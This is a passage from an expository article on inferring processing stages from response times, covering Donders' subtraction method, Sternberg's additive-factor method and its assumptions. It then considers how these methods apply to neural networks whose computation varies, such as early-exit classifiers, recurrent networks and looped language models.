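# Inferring processing stages in neural networks from response time and computation

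## How response times have been used to find stages of thought

Response time is the time from presenting an input to receiving the answer. Psychologists have measured it since the 1860s to try to infer the steps in between, because the steps by which a person recognises a digit or picks a word are too quick for the person to notice. The best-known method for inferring these steps is the additive-factor method, which Saul Sternberg introduced in 1969. An experimenter makes a task harder in two ways, separately and then together, and checks whether the combined delay equals the sum of the separate delays. If it does, the two difficulties probably affect different steps, one of which follows the other. If the combined delay is larger or smaller than the sum, they probably both affect at least one of the same steps.

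An experimenter can also use this procedure on an artificial neural network that takes longer over some inputs than others, doing the same calculation with the network's response times. How much of the inference still holds for a network depends on what the method assumed about people.

### Donders and the subtraction method

In 1850 the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of a nerve impulse. He stimulated a frog's nerve at two points, one further from the muscle than the other, and timed how long the muscle took to twitch in each case. The difference between the two times was how long the impulse took to travel the extra length of nerve, which gave a speed of no more than 100 feet per second.

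Franciscus Donders, a professor of physiology in Utrecht, wanted to measure how long thought takes. In *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The speed of mental processes", 1868), he listed twelve steps between a stimulus reaching a sense organ and the hand giving a signal. The whole sequence could take as little as a seventh of a second. He calculated from the known speed of nerves that forming the idea and deciding to act took less than a tenth of a second, but he could not rule out that they took no time at all.

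Donders added a mental operation to a task and measured how much longer people took to respond. In one experiment, he attached electrodes to both of a person's feet and shocked one foot, and the person responded with the hand on the same side. People took 0.066 seconds longer on average when they didn't know beforehand which foot would be shocked, after a correction for the left hand being slightly slower than the right. Donders took this as the time needed to tell which side had felt the shock and to direct the will to the matching hand. When he used red and white lights instead, with a different hand for each colour, the extra time averaged 0.154 seconds over five people.

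The scheme grew to three tasks, which the Donders Institute's *Biography F.C. Donders* describes with lamps and buttons. In the simple task, one lamp lights and the person presses one button. In the go/no-go task, there are two lamps and the person presses the button for only one. In the choice task, each lamp has its own button. Go/no-go time minus simple time should give the time needed to tell the lamps apart, and choice time minus go/no-go time should give the time needed to choose a response.

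Donders's method assumes that the rest of the task stays the same when the extra operation is added. He asserted this in a single sentence, yet he had faulted Helmholtz for a very similar assumption. Helmholtz had tried to time human nerves by stimulating the skin at two distances from the brain and attributing the whole difference in response time to the nerves. Donders objected that the brain might not process the two sensations equally fast. His own experiment is open to the same objection. A person who knows that the shock is coming to the left foot can get the left hand ready. Without that knowledge, the hand may be less ready and the movement itself may take longer, in which case the 0.066 seconds includes more than a decision.

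"Pure insertion" is the assumption that adding an operation to a task leaves the other operations unchanged. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) explains how to test it. The test compares a basic task, a version with one operation added, a version with a different operation added, and a version with both. If the assumption holds, each operation must add the same amount of time whether or not the other is present. Sternberg credits Taylor with running this test in 1966, almost a century after Donders, and notes that applications of subtraction have often included no test of the assumption.

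*Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), a draft textbook chapter, reports that some studies also found shorter times for the choice task than for the go/no-go task, which cannot happen if the choice task contains everything in the go/no-go task and something more. The chapter attributes this to practice. People become expert at whatever they repeat, and an expert's time on one task is not comparable with a novice's time on another.

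### Varying factors within one task

*The discovery of processing stages* (Sternberg, 1969) extended Donders' method. It kept the idea that response time is a sum of parts but dropped the comparison of tasks. The participant does one task throughout, while the experimenter varies properties of the input, such as its legibility. Each property is called a factor, and each of its values is a level. The aim is to find stages, which are functionally distinct processes that follow one another in time.

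Suppose that people have to decide whether a printed word names an animal. The print is either clear or faint, and the word is either common or rare. These are invented mean response times in milliseconds (thousandths of a second):

| | Clear print | Faint print |
|---|---|---|
| Common word | 400 | 450 |
| Rare word | 480 | 530 |

Faint print adds 50 ms to the response time for both common and rare words, and rarity adds 80 ms whether the print is faint or clear. Psychologists call such effects additive, meaning that the effect of one factor is the same at every level of the other. A stage that reads the letters, followed by a stage that looks up the word, would produce this pattern. Faint print slows the reading by 50 ms, so the look-up starts 50 ms later but takes the same amount of time.

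If the last time were 580 ms instead of 530, faint print would still add 50 ms for a common word, but it would add 100 ms for a rare one. This is called an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Two successive stages, each slowed by only one of the factors, would not produce an interaction, but a single process affected by both easily could. For example, a reader might fill in faint letters by guessing likely words, which would work badly when the word is rare.

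Aschenbrenner and Balota (2019), in *Additive Effects of Item-Specific and Congruency Sequence Effects in the Vocal Stroop*, state the rule as most psychologists use it: variables influence separate stages if their effects are additive and a shared stage if they interact. Sternberg's own version, in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (2013), is weaker. He wrote that additive effects support the belief in separate stages but do not imply it, since other arrangements can also produce additive effects.

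In that paper, Sternberg also treats a stage as a process that happens at some point in time, but not necessarily in its own part of the machinery. This corrects a common misreading of diagrams that show stages as boxes joined by arrows, where people take the boxes to be parts of a machine and assume information flows through them in one direction. For example, a reader may identify a letter, see the letters around it, and then revise the first identification. The revision can be a separate stage even if it uses the same letter-recognising apparatus.

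Working within one task has two advantages over subtraction. First, every cell of the table involves the same operations, running faster or slower, so the experimenter doesn't have to assume pure insertion (that adding one operation leaves the others unchanged). Second, the data can contradict the theory. If the task has the two supposed stages, the response time in the last cell should be 530 milliseconds, but the experimenter may find 580. A single subtraction can't provide this test, because it yields a number of milliseconds whether or not the supposed stages exist.

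Sternberg contrasts two lines of research on sleep deprivation whose different methods led to different conclusions. Researchers who compared tasks found that tired people did worse on a wide range of them, and concluded that sleepiness impairs all cognitive functioning. Andries Sanders and colleagues instead crossed sleep loss with other factors within one task, and their results pointed to an effect on identifying the stimulus but not on selecting the response. Both sets of findings can be correct, because if every task that can be scored involves some perception, a purely perceptual impairment will worsen performance on all of them.

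Varying a factor can sometimes change the task, though. If faint print made people read words letter by letter instead of whole, the faint condition would include an operation that the clear condition lacked, and the experimenter would again be comparing different tasks without knowing it. Sternberg requires a persuasive argument that the operations are the same at all the levels used, and he accepts that the conclusions are only as strong as that argument.

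### The memory-scanning experiment

The standard illustration of the method builds on a task from *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966). People memorised between one and six digits, saw a test digit, and pulled one lever if it belonged to the memorised set and another if it did not. Each additional digit in memory added about 38 ms to the mean response time, and the increase was very close to linear. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time. The times for "yes" and "no" answers rose at about the same rate, which suggested that people check the whole set even after finding a match.

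On this theory, the slope of the line is the time for one comparison. The intercept, which is the line's value at zero digits, is the total time for everything that happens once per trial, including forming an internal representation of the test digit and moving the hand.

Sternberg's *Two operations in character recognition* (1967) added a second factor, the legibility of the test digit. Twelve students at the University of Pennsylvania held one, two or four digits in memory. The test digit appeared for 44 ms, either intact or with a checkerboard pattern over it. If people compare something like a raw image of the digit with what they remember, the checkerboard should slow every comparison, so the total delay should grow with the size of the set. This interaction would make the line steeper when response time is plotted against set size. If people first clean up the digit and compare only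 the cleaned-up version, the checkerboard should add the same delay at every set size, and the lines for intact and degraded digits should be parallel.

Each student came twice, about a week apart, and the results differed somewhat between the sessions:

| Effect of the checkerboard | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the intercept | 67.1 ms | 63.7 ms |
| Added to the slope, per digit in memory | 7.6 ms | 2.7 ms |

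In both sessions, most of the delay was in the intercept. But the slope also rose in the first session. That rise was statistically significant and was 21 percent of the time for a comparison, so the checkerboard delayed responses by about 23 ms more with four digits in memory than with one. In the second session the rise was not significant. Later authors usually leave out the first session. Aschenbrenner and Balota, for example, report only that the quality of the test digit is additive with the size of the set.

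Because the checkerboard mainly affected the intercept, Sternberg inferred two separate operations, one that encodes the digit and one that compares it with memory. He used the small interaction to infer what the encoding produces. If it produced the digit's name, the checkerboard would not slow the comparisons, because a name contains no trace of the pattern. But some of the visual damage evidently affected the comparisons, at least at first, so people must be comparing a representation of the digit's physical features.

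Sternberg considered ways the slope could rise without any single comparison becoming slower. Perhaps a spoiled digit was sometimes ambiguous, and people checked two candidate names against memory instead of one. That would also make people wrongly say "yes" on about 9.5 percent of the "no" trials with four digits in memory. The actual rate was 4.5 percent among all twenty people in the first session, including eight whom he later dropped for inaccuracy. But he could not rule out that people who expected spoiled digits held several variants of each memorised digit and so had more comparisons to make.

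The evidence for additivity in the second session is weaker than its later reputation suggests. The analysis used six pairs of students, and the change in slope ranged from a decrease of 6.3 ms per digit in one pair to an increase of 16.2 ms per digit in another. The difference between the sessions was not significant, so the data do not firmly establish that the interaction shrank with practice. They do support the conclusion that legibility mostly affects something other than the comparisons.

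### From people to networks

An artificial neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between them. The units usually form layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another and passes it to the next. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. In a feed-forward network, the numbers go through each layer once, in order. A recurrent network feeds its own results back in and updates them over several steps. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and normally make one forward pass for each token they write.

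A stage in Sternberg's sense is a process in time, and layers are the parts of the network that carry it out. One stage may span several layers, and in a recurrent network the same layer may serve in more than one stage.

Outsiders can use many of the most capable language models only through a website or a programming interface. They can send any input and read the output, but cannot inspect the connection strengths or the numbers passing between layers. Psychologists have long worked under the same restriction. Sternberg wrote that in the digit experiment "the stimulus is lost until the response occurs". His method requires control over the inputs and a record of how long each answer took, and an outsider may well have both. A network with fixed connection strengths also does not improve with practice between queries, which removes one of the complications in Sternberg's two sessions.

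Response times can't reveal stages in an ordinary feed-forward network, because the network does the same amount of computation for every input. A fifty-layer image classifier uses all fifty layers and the same number of multiplications whether a photograph of a cat is sharp or covered by a checkerboard. A blurred or cluttered picture may lead to more errors or a less confident answer, but it doesn't take longer to process. Small differences in clock time come from the computer, not the picture. In a two-by-two experiment, all four cells would therefore hold the same number. Both effects would be zero, and so trivially additive, whether or not the network had separate stages.

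The method is therefore useful only where the amount of processing varies with the input. For example, some networks stop at an intermediate layer once their confidence is high enough, some recurrent networks run until their output settles, and some language models write out more reasoning before answering harder questions.

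## What additive effects imply and what they assume

Successive stages produce additive effects because their durations add up to the response time. Suppose that on every trial of the word task, the response time is T = A + B, where A is the reading time and B is the look-up time. Faint print lengthens only A, and word rarity lengthens only B. Psychologists call it selective influence when a factor changes the duration of only one process.

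Both durations vary from trial to trial, so the prediction concerns their means. Let a be the mean reading time for clear print, and p the delay that faint print adds to it. Let b be the mean look-up time for a common word, and r the delay that rarity adds. The four mean response times are then:

| | Clear print | Faint print |
|---|---|---|
| Common word | a + b | a + p + b |
| Rare word | a + b + r | a + p + b + r |

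The interaction contrast is the time with both factors slow, minus the two times with one slow, plus the time with neither slow:

(a + p + b + r) − (a + p + b) − (a + b + r) + (a + b) = 0

Every term cancels, whatever the sizes of the delays. With the invented times used earlier, the contrast is 530 − 450 − 480 + 400 = 0 ms. If the 530 ms time were 580 ms instead, the contrast would be 50 ms.

The cancellation does not require A and B to be independent. The mean of a sum equals the sum of the means even when the parts are correlated, as they would be if a tired person read slowly and looked words up slowly on the same trials. The cancellation requires only that the mean of A dep

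end only on the print and the mean of B only on the word. Dzhafarov and Kujala (2011) point out in *Selectivity in Probabilistic Causality* that this condition is weak. For example, rarity could make reading times more variable, as long as it didn't change their mean. Zhang and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Noncontextuality with Marginal Selectivity in Reconstructing Mental Architectures*, describe Sternberg's original analysis as limited to independent durations, but the prediction for means holds without independence.

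The prediction depends on the scale of measurement. In the invented data, faint print multiplies the time for a common word by 1.125 and the time for a rare word by about 1.10, so an experimenter who analysed the logarithms of the times would find an interaction. Sternberg argues that additive effects on a transformed measure are evidence for separate processes only if some plausible mechanism would make the processes' contributions sum on that scale. The mechanism is obvious for time itself, because the durations of processes that run one after another add up, but he could think of none for the square root of time.

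### Predictions about variances and whole distributions

Very different mechanisms can produce the same four mean response times. The three described below all give means of 400, 450, 480 and 530 ms. To keep the arithmetic simple, in each one a clear, common word always takes exactly 400 ms.

- **Independent stages.** Faint print adds 100 ms to reading on a random half of trials and nothing on the rest. Rarity adds 160 ms to look-up on a random half of trials, and the two halves have nothing to do with each other.
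- **Stages linked by attention.** The delays are the same, but both occur on the same half of trials. On the other half, neither factor has any effect.
- **Alternate pathways.** On each trial the person uses one of two routes to the answer, chosen at random. One route takes 400 ms, or 500 ms if the print is faint. The other takes 400 ms, or 560 ms if the word is rare.

The means do not distinguish these mechanisms, but the variances (the average squared distances from the mean, here in squared milliseconds) do:

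| Mechanism | Clear, common | Faint, common | Clear, rare | Faint, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stages | 0 | 2,500 | 6,400 | 8,900 |
| Stages linked by attention | 0 | 2,500 | 6,400 | 16,900 |
| Alternate pathways | 0 | 2,500 | 6,400 | 900 |

When two durations are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If each factor also changes the variance of only its own stage, its effect on the variance of T is the same at both levels of the other factor. The first row shows this, with 2,500 + 6,400 = 8,900 and an interaction contrast of zero on the variance. That contrast is 8,000 for the linked stages and −8,000 for the alternate pathways.

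Independence also leads to a prediction about the whole distribution of response times. Adding the time of a random trial with both factors fast to that of a random trial with both slow gives a sum of one fast reading, one slow reading, one fast look-up and one slow look-up. Adding the times of a trial where only the print is faint and a trial where only the word is rare gives a sum with the same four components. If the stages are independent, the two kinds of sum must therefore have the same distribution. To run this summation test, an experimenter adds every time in one cell to every time in its partner cell, so 100 trials per cell give 10,000 sums for each pair of cells.

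In the example, independent stages pass the test because both kinds of sum take the values 800, 900, 960 and 1,060 ms equally often. The linked stages fail because the trials with both factors fast or both slow give sums of only 800 and 1,060 ms, while the mixed trials give all four values. Both kinds of sum still average 930 ms, so comparing means would miss the difference.

A similar test for alternate pathways, the mixture test, pools times instead of adding them. If processing uses alternate pathways, the pooled times from the two matched cells should have the same distribution as the pooled times from the two mixed cells. In the example, half the times in each pool are 400 ms, a quarter are 500 ms and a quarter are 560 ms.

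In 1993 Roberts and Sternberg applied these tests to experiments in detection, identification, classification and overlapping tasks. Sternberg reports that the model of stages with independent durations passed in all five data sets, and that the competing models did not. Those were an alternate-pathways model, whose predictions for the variances were far off, and a version of the cascade model, in which each level continuously passes on partial results. These results are much better evidence for stages than additive means alone, at least in those tasks.

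A failure of these tests is harder to interpret. The linked stages in the example are real, and each factor affects only one of them. The arrangement follows an example by Dzhafarov and Kujala, in which an observer switches between an attentive state and an inattentive one where the stimuli make no difference. They show that the influence is selective even though the two outputs are correlated. Sternberg warns that an uncontrolled condition that varies from trial to trial can make the stronger predictions fail even when the processes are separate. He concedes that, without assuming independence, there were few ways to tell a stage model from some of its competitors.

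Independence may be a poor assumption for neural networks. A deterministic network takes the same number of steps each time it receives the same input, so the spread within a cell comes from differences among the inputs. For example, some arithmetic problems may take a language model longer both to restate and to solve. This doesn't affect the tests if the extra time is the same in all four cells. But if the factors have larger effects on the problems that take longer, the variance and summation tests can fail even though the means still add.

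### Succession and selective influence

Durations add only if the processes run one at a time and the response requires both to finish. If reading and look-up ran at the same time, the slower one would determine the total time, and a small delay in the faster one would have no effect.

Schweickert, Fisher and Goldstein (2010) point out in *Additive Factors and Stages of Mental Processes in Task Networks* that processes running one after another can still produce an interaction if another process runs alongside them. Suppose a third process starts when the word appears and always takes 470 ms, and the response has to wait for it. Common words would otherwise take at most 450 ms, even in faint print, so they now take 470 ms in either print. Rare words already take at least 480 ms, so their times stay at 480 ms in clear print and 530 ms in faint print. The effect of the print is now 0 ms for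 common words and 50 ms for rare words, a contrast of 50 ms. A third process that took only 300 ms would leave the effects additive.

Selective influence can fail even when the factors have additive effects on mean response time. Suppose faint print slows the look-up as well as the reading. Both factors then affect the look-up, but if their delays within it add, their effects on the total time are still additive. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that each factor affects a different stage. The same error would occur if the factors interacted in two stages by equal and opposite amounts, such as 20 ms and −20 ms, because the interactions would cancel in the total.

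Unselective factors can also hide stages that exist. Suppose a process has three stages, and each of three factors slows a different pair of them. Any two factors then share a stage, so every pair of factors may interact. If they all do, an experimenter who takes each interaction as a sign of a single process will find no boundaries between stages.

The property an experimenter varies is sometimes not the one that has a selective effect. Sternberg gives an example from research on accuracy, in which pigeons judged the brightness of a light. Researchers had tried to measure an observer's bias towards one answer separately from the ability to distinguish stimuli, but their measures of bias changed whenever the stimuli became harder to distinguish. This seems to have happened because harder stimuli also changed how the rewards were divided between the two answers. When the experimenters controlled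 that division directly, the birds' bias stayed roughly constant. Garbling the questions given to a language model could cause a similar problem, because it may also change their length.

For mean response times to be additive, each factor only has to leave the mean duration of the other stage unchanged. Stricter definitions of selectivity matter for tests that use the whole distribution. Marginal selectivity requires that rarity not change the distribution of reading times and that the print not change the distribution of look-up times. Zhang and Dzhafarov use a still stricter definition, which requires a random quantity R whose distribution neither factor changes. Reading time must be a function of only the print and R, and look-up time a function of only rarity and R. In the attention example, R is the person's state of attention.

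Durations can satisfy marginal selectivity without meeting the stricter definition. Suppose that reading and look-up times rise and fall together perfectly in three of the four cells, but move in exactly opposite directions when the print is faint and the word is rare. Each duration could have the same distribution whatever the level of the other factor, and the means would add. But no single R could produce this pattern. In the first three cells, reading times for faint print move with look-up times for common words, which move with reading times for clear print, which move with look-up times for rare words. Reading times for faint print would therefore have to move with look-up times for rare words, but they move in the opposite direction. At least one of the durations must therefore depend on both factors, and this dependence can't be detected from the means.

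### What the first stage passes on

A stage usually depends on the results of earlier stages. For example, a reader must read some letters before looking up a word. The method therefore assumes constant stage output, which means that a harder input may make the first stage take longer but must not make its result any worse.

Sternberg notes that the term "constant" needs care, because the content of the result changes from one word to the next. He distinguishes the material a process works on from the way it works. Two stages can be separately modifiable even if one supplies the other's material. For response times, the factor that slows the first stage must not change that material in a way that alters how long the second stage takes.

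Suppose the look-up takes 120 ms plus 40 ms for each comparison with a stored word. A common word needs two comparisons and a rare word needs four, so the look-up takes 200 or 280 ms. Reading takes 200 ms for clear print and 250 ms for faint print. In the faint condition, though, the reading stage hands on letters that are still fuzzy, and each comparison then takes 60 ms. The look-up now takes 240 ms for a common word and 360 ms for a rare one. The total times are:

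| | Clear print | Faint print |
|---|---|---|
| Common word | 400 | 490 |
| Rare word | 480 | 610 |

Faint print adds 90 ms for a common word and 130 ms for a rare one, an interaction of 40 ms, even though the reading stage finishes before the look-up begins and the two stages do different jobs. If the reading stage had instead taken 290 ms on faint print and passed on clean letters, the times in the faint column would have been 490 and 570 ms, and the effects would have been additive. Sternberg's checkerboard experiment may be a real case of an interaction between separate stages, since in the first session the pattern over the digit seemed to slow the later comparisons as well as the encoding.

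Constant output is sufficient for additivity but not necessary. If fuzzy letters added a fixed 40 ms to the look-up of any word, common or rare, the contrast would still be zero. The experimenter would then wrongly attribute the whole effect of faint print to the reading stage, although part of it arose in the look-up.

This assumption looks especially doubtful for neural networks. Their layers pass on lists of numbers that can be slightly or badly distorted, and nothing forces an early process to clean up its result before a later one uses it. If a recurrent network ran its first process for a fixed number of update steps, it would pass on a worse result when the input was degraded. It would come closer to meeting the assumption if it kept updating until the result was clean.

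### The logic of the inference

Additive effects follow from stages and selective influence, but the reverse inference is not a deduction. Researchers usually infer separate stages from additivity and a shared stage from an interaction. Schweickert and colleagues describe both conclusions as plausible explanations that the data do not logically imply.

Sternberg therefore treats additivity as a successful prediction that supports the hypotheses of stages and selective influence together. Van Zandt and Ratcliff had written in 1995 that the argument "depends heavily on the assumption of selective influence". Sternberg replied that an experimenter needs no independent evidence for selective influence, because the additive result is itself evidence for it. This seems right, but independent evidence is still useful. How much a successful prediction supports a hypothesis depends on how likely the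 same result would be if the hypothesis were false. An additive result is less likely to come from an accidental cancellation if there is already some reason to think that the factors affect different processes.

Additivity is better evidence that two processes are distinct than that one follows the other. In the alternate pathways example, the two routes are separate processes and each factor slows only one of them, but a person never uses both on the same trial. Sternberg wrote in 2013 that in every alternative model so far shown to produce additive effects, the additivity came from distinct processes, each with its own factor. These models therefore mainly weaken the case that one process follows the other.

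Additivity also supports separate stages only if both factors clearly affect response time, since a factor with no effect is trivially additive with any other.

An interaction shows that at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which one. The factors may share a stage, a third process may be running in parallel, or a degraded first stage may be passing a worse result to the next. Even if the factors share a stage, the task may contain other stages that neither affects. Sternberg concludes that a failed prediction may be less informative than a successful one. An experimenter who finds an interaction can try other factors, and should give up on the proposed stages only if a reasonable range of factors fails.

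### Processes and processors

Sternberg writes that, in the simplest case, support for a two-stage model means only that the interval between stimulus and response can be divided at some point, with one process before that point and another after it. He calls a diagram of this sequence a flow chart, in which the boxes are processes and the arrows mean "then". A circuit diagram instead shows the processors that carry out the processes, and its arrows show where information travels.

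A stage model can describe a system with feedback. Suppose a reader identifies a letter, then revises that identification after seeing the neighbouring letters. The flow chart has two boxes, one for the first identification and one for the revision, but the circuit diagram may have a single box with an arrow from its output back to its input. The psychologist Donald Broadbent confused the two kinds of diagram in 1984 when he described a stage model as a pipeline carrying information from the senses to the muscles. A pipeline would rule out feedback, which would make stage models incompatible with any theory in which expectations affect perception.

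Stages can also follow one another without exchanging information. Someone who has to recognise two unrelated words may process them one at a time because the machinery for recognising words can handle only one. Sternberg calls a stage completion-controlled if it only waits for an earlier one to end, and data-dependent if it uses the earlier one's result. Constant output from the earlier stage matters only when the later stage is data-dependent, since a completion-controlled stage receives no information that could be degraded.

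Neural networks normally reuse the same processor. A language model that writes out its reasoning puts every token through the same layers. If it spends 40 tokens restating a problem and the next 100 solving it, restating and solving can be separate stages even though the same layers do both. Each new token depends on the tokens already written, so the layers use results from the first stage during the second. An engineer may know every connection in such a model and still not know what its stages are or how they are ordered.

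Additive effects on response time do not by themselves show which stage comes first, because A + B equals B + A. They also do not show that each process runs only once. Sternberg notes that two processes that alternate can give the same total times as two uninterrupted stages. A language model could therefore produce the same additive effects whether it restated the whole problem before working on it or restated and worked on one sentence at a time.

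## Choosing a measure of processing time in a neural network

An experimenter can measure a person's response time with a clock. For a neural network, there are several alternatives, such as the number of layers that run before it answers or the number of tokens it writes. The quantity used in place of response time is the duration measure. Most of these measures go up when the input gets harder, but the additive-factor method also requires the total to be a sum of the durations of successive processes.

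| Duration measure | Unit | What ends the count | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit layer | Layers that run before the answer | Usually, confidence above a threshold | A record of the exit |
| Settling cycles | Updates of a recurrent network | A stable or confident output | The output after every update |
| Learned halting | Passes through a repeated block of layers | A trained stopping component | A record of the passes |
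| Accumulated samples | Noisy runs of the whole network | Enough total evidence for one answer | A record of the samples |
| Stable layer | Layers before the answer stops changing | Nothing, since every layer runs | The numbers at every layer |
| Reasoning tokens | Tokens before the final answer | An end marker that the model writes | The token count |
| Clock time | Seconds | The arrival of the answer | None |

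### Exit layers

An early-exit network has extra classifiers at some of its intermediate layers. If one of them produces a good enough answer, the network gives that answer and skips the remaining layers. MSDNet, from *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (2017), is a well-known early-exit image classifier. Taylor, Shekhar and Taylor timed a version with 38 layers and exits at layers 10, 17, 24, 31 and 38 in *Response Time Analysis for Explainability of Visual Processing in CNNs*. The network answered at the first exit where its confidence reached a threshold.

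Language models can exit early too. Normally they compute a probability for every possible next token after the last layer. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), the model also does this after intermediate layers and outputs a token as soon as its confidence passes a threshold. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) applies the same kind of rule to classification, using the probability of the most likely label as the confidence. If an answer has several tokens, each has its own exit layer, and the processing time for the whole answer is the sum of the layers used for each token.

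Dependence between tokens complicates that sum. At each layer, a language model uses that layer's results for earlier tokens, but a token that exits at layer 10 has no results for layer 11 or later. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* copies the exit layer's results to the later layers, which introduces some error. A factor that changes where the first tokens exit could therefore change how the model processes later ones.

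Other stopping rules are possible. *An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models* (2024) describes exiting when two consecutive layers give similar results, or when a separately trained classifier signals the network to stop. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) adds voting, where the network stops once enough exits agree. It also describes HASHEE, which groups inputs, for example by frequency, and assigns each group an exit layer without using confidence. Under such a rule, a rare word might exit later than a common one even if it were no harder to process. An experimenter therefore needs to know the stopping rule before interpreting the effect of any factor.

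The layers run one after another, so an exit layer is a sum of successive steps, but it is less clear that it is a sum of stage durations. Suppose faint print made a network spend six layers on reading a word instead of four. Look-up would then have to start at layer 7 instead of layer 5. But the two layers have different connection strengths, and layer 7 can begin the look-up only if training happened to give it that ability. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined ordinary language models without early exits and found no sign that later steps of a calculation moved to later layers. This is reason to doubt that a delay in one process simply postpones the next in networks of this type.

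### How fixed exits can create an interaction

Even if the underlying processing is additive, the exits may hide it. Suppose that an input needs a certain depth of processing and that the network answers at the first exit at or beyond that depth. The exits are at layers 10, 17, 24, 31 and 38. One input needs a depth of 12, and each of two factors adds 4:

| | Needed depth | Exit layer |
|---|---|---|
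| Neither factor | 12 | 17 |
| First factor only | 16 | 17 |
| Second factor only | 16 | 17 |
| Both factors | 20 | 24 |

The interaction contrast for needed depth is 20 − 16 − 16 + 12 = 0. For the exit layer it is 24 − 17 − 17 + 17 = 7. Neither factor alone changes the exit layer, but together they delay the answer by seven layers, so an experimenter would wrongly infer a shared stage. An input that needed a depth of 15 would produce the opposite error, with exits at layers 17, 24, 24 and 24 and a contrast of −7.

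Averaging over inputs can remove the distortion. Suppose that the inputs need depths of 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 equally often, so that they are spread evenly over the gap between two exits:

| Needed depth with neither factor | Exit with neither | Exit with one | Exit with both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12 or 13 | 17 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 14, 15 or 16 | 17 | 24 | 24 | −7 |
| 17 | 17 | 24 | 31 | 0 |
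| Mean of all seven | 17 | 21 | 25 | 0 |

Each factor now adds exactly 4 layers to the mean, because a single factor pushes four of the seven inputs past an exit and each of those four gains 7 layers.

This doesn't work near the last exit, because the network has to answer at layer 38 however hard the input is. If the needed depths were spread evenly from 28 to 34, the mean exit would be 34 with neither factor, 38 with one and 38 with both, a contrast of −4. The first exit causes a similar problem, because no input can leave before layer 10. Needed depths spread evenly from 1 to 7 would give means of 10, 11 and 15, a contrast of 3. An experimenter should therefore check how many inputs in each cell leave at the first or last exit.

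The spread also has to be roughly even. If most inputs need a depth of about 12, testing thousands more will only make the false interaction more statistically significant. Varying the confidence threshold may help, because the same input needs more depth when the threshold is higher. Taylor and colleagues averaged over the full range of thresholds, but this does not guarantee an even spread.

### Updates in recurrent networks

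A recurrent network uses the same connections at every update, so an unfinished process can continue at the next update and the process after it can start later. This makes it more natural to treat the number of updates, rather than the number of layers, as a sum of stage durations.

But training can make the number of updates a network takes to reach its answer useless as a measure of processing time. *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual training method, which runs a network for a fixed number of updates, makes it reach its answer on the last update for any input. The paper instead uses a method that makes the network's activity settle, changing less and less with each update.

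They calculated the network's uncertainty after each update and used the area under the uncertainty curve as its response time, rather than the number of updates until it settled. In one task, the network had to determine whether two dots were on the same object. The area was larger when the dots were further apart, and people also take longer in those cases. This shows that harder inputs produce larger values, but it does not test additivity.

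The area under the uncertainty curve depends on how uncertain the network is as well as how long it stays uncertain. Ten updates at an uncertainty of 1.0 give the same area as twenty at 0.5. A factor that made the network less certain throughout would therefore increase the area even if the answer settled at the same update. The area can be used to measure duration if uncertainty stays near a fixed level until the network has its answer and then drops to zero. An experimenter can check for this pattern by plotting the curve.

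In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte, 2026), an image classifier produces a set of probabilities after each of five updates, then combines the five sets using weights that depend on the image. The "time used" is the average of the update numbers, calculated with the same weights. It increased when the researchers covered part of the image, and it correlated with people's response times. But the network has no stopping rule, and two images can get about the same score even if the network processes them quite differently, as when one has its weight split evenly between the first and last updates and the other has nearly all its weight on the third.

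### Learned halting in looped language models

Looped language models send each token through the same block of layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of these models that make up to four passes. After each pass, a small trained component called the exit gate outputs a probability of stopping. The model combines these outputs into a cumulative probability of having stopped, and stops processing the token when that probability reaches a threshold.

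The gate first trains together with the rest of the model, with a penalty that discourages it from always choosing the last pass. It then trains alone, with the rest of the model frozen, on how much each additional pass improved the prediction of the next token. The gate learns to stop when the improvement is small. The number of passes therefore reflects an estimate of whether more processing would be worthwhile, and the gate could stop a stage before it is finished.

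Two later papers, *Closing the Loop* (2026) and *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), use the same general design with up to four passes. Some looped models receive the input only at the first pass, while others receive it again at every pass (*Solve the Loop*, 2026). When a model receives the input at every pass, a degraded input could slow a late stage directly, even if an early stage had already cleaned it up. The model in *Closing the Loop* receives the input only once, so its later passes depend on the output of earlier ones.

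A reported number of passes can also mean several different things, as Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, showed. They trained looped models with up to eight passes and compared three numbers:

- the average that the stopping probabilities predict
- the passes that a token runs before the stopping rule ends its processing
- the passes that a batch of tokens runs when the computer processes them together, which continue until the slowest token has stopped

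In one illustration, the stopping probabilities for a token give an average of 3.7 passes. But 18 percent of the probability falls on the eighth pass, so a model that stops only when the running total reaches 90 percent runs all eight. In trained models, the predicted average also differed from the number of passes run. With one training method, the predicted average was below four passes, but tokens ran between 7.6 and 7.9 on average. With another, a model with 370 million parameters had a predicted average of 4.1 passes, but individual tokens ran 2.8 on average and batches of 32 ran 4.4.

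Of these numbers, only the count of passes a token runs before stopping can serve as its duration. Even that count would be nearly useless in the models that ran almost all eight passes, because a factor could hardly increase it. A model with a maximum of four passes can give a token only four values, so its steps are coarse, like those of a network with a few exits.

There is some evidence that the number of passes tracks how much computation a token needs. In a model whose tokens did stop early, Wu and colleagues shuffled the numbers of passes among the tokens. The model's predictions got worse by 0.008 bits per byte of text, although the total computation was unchanged. The difference was small but larger than the measurement noise.

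### Samples added up to a threshold

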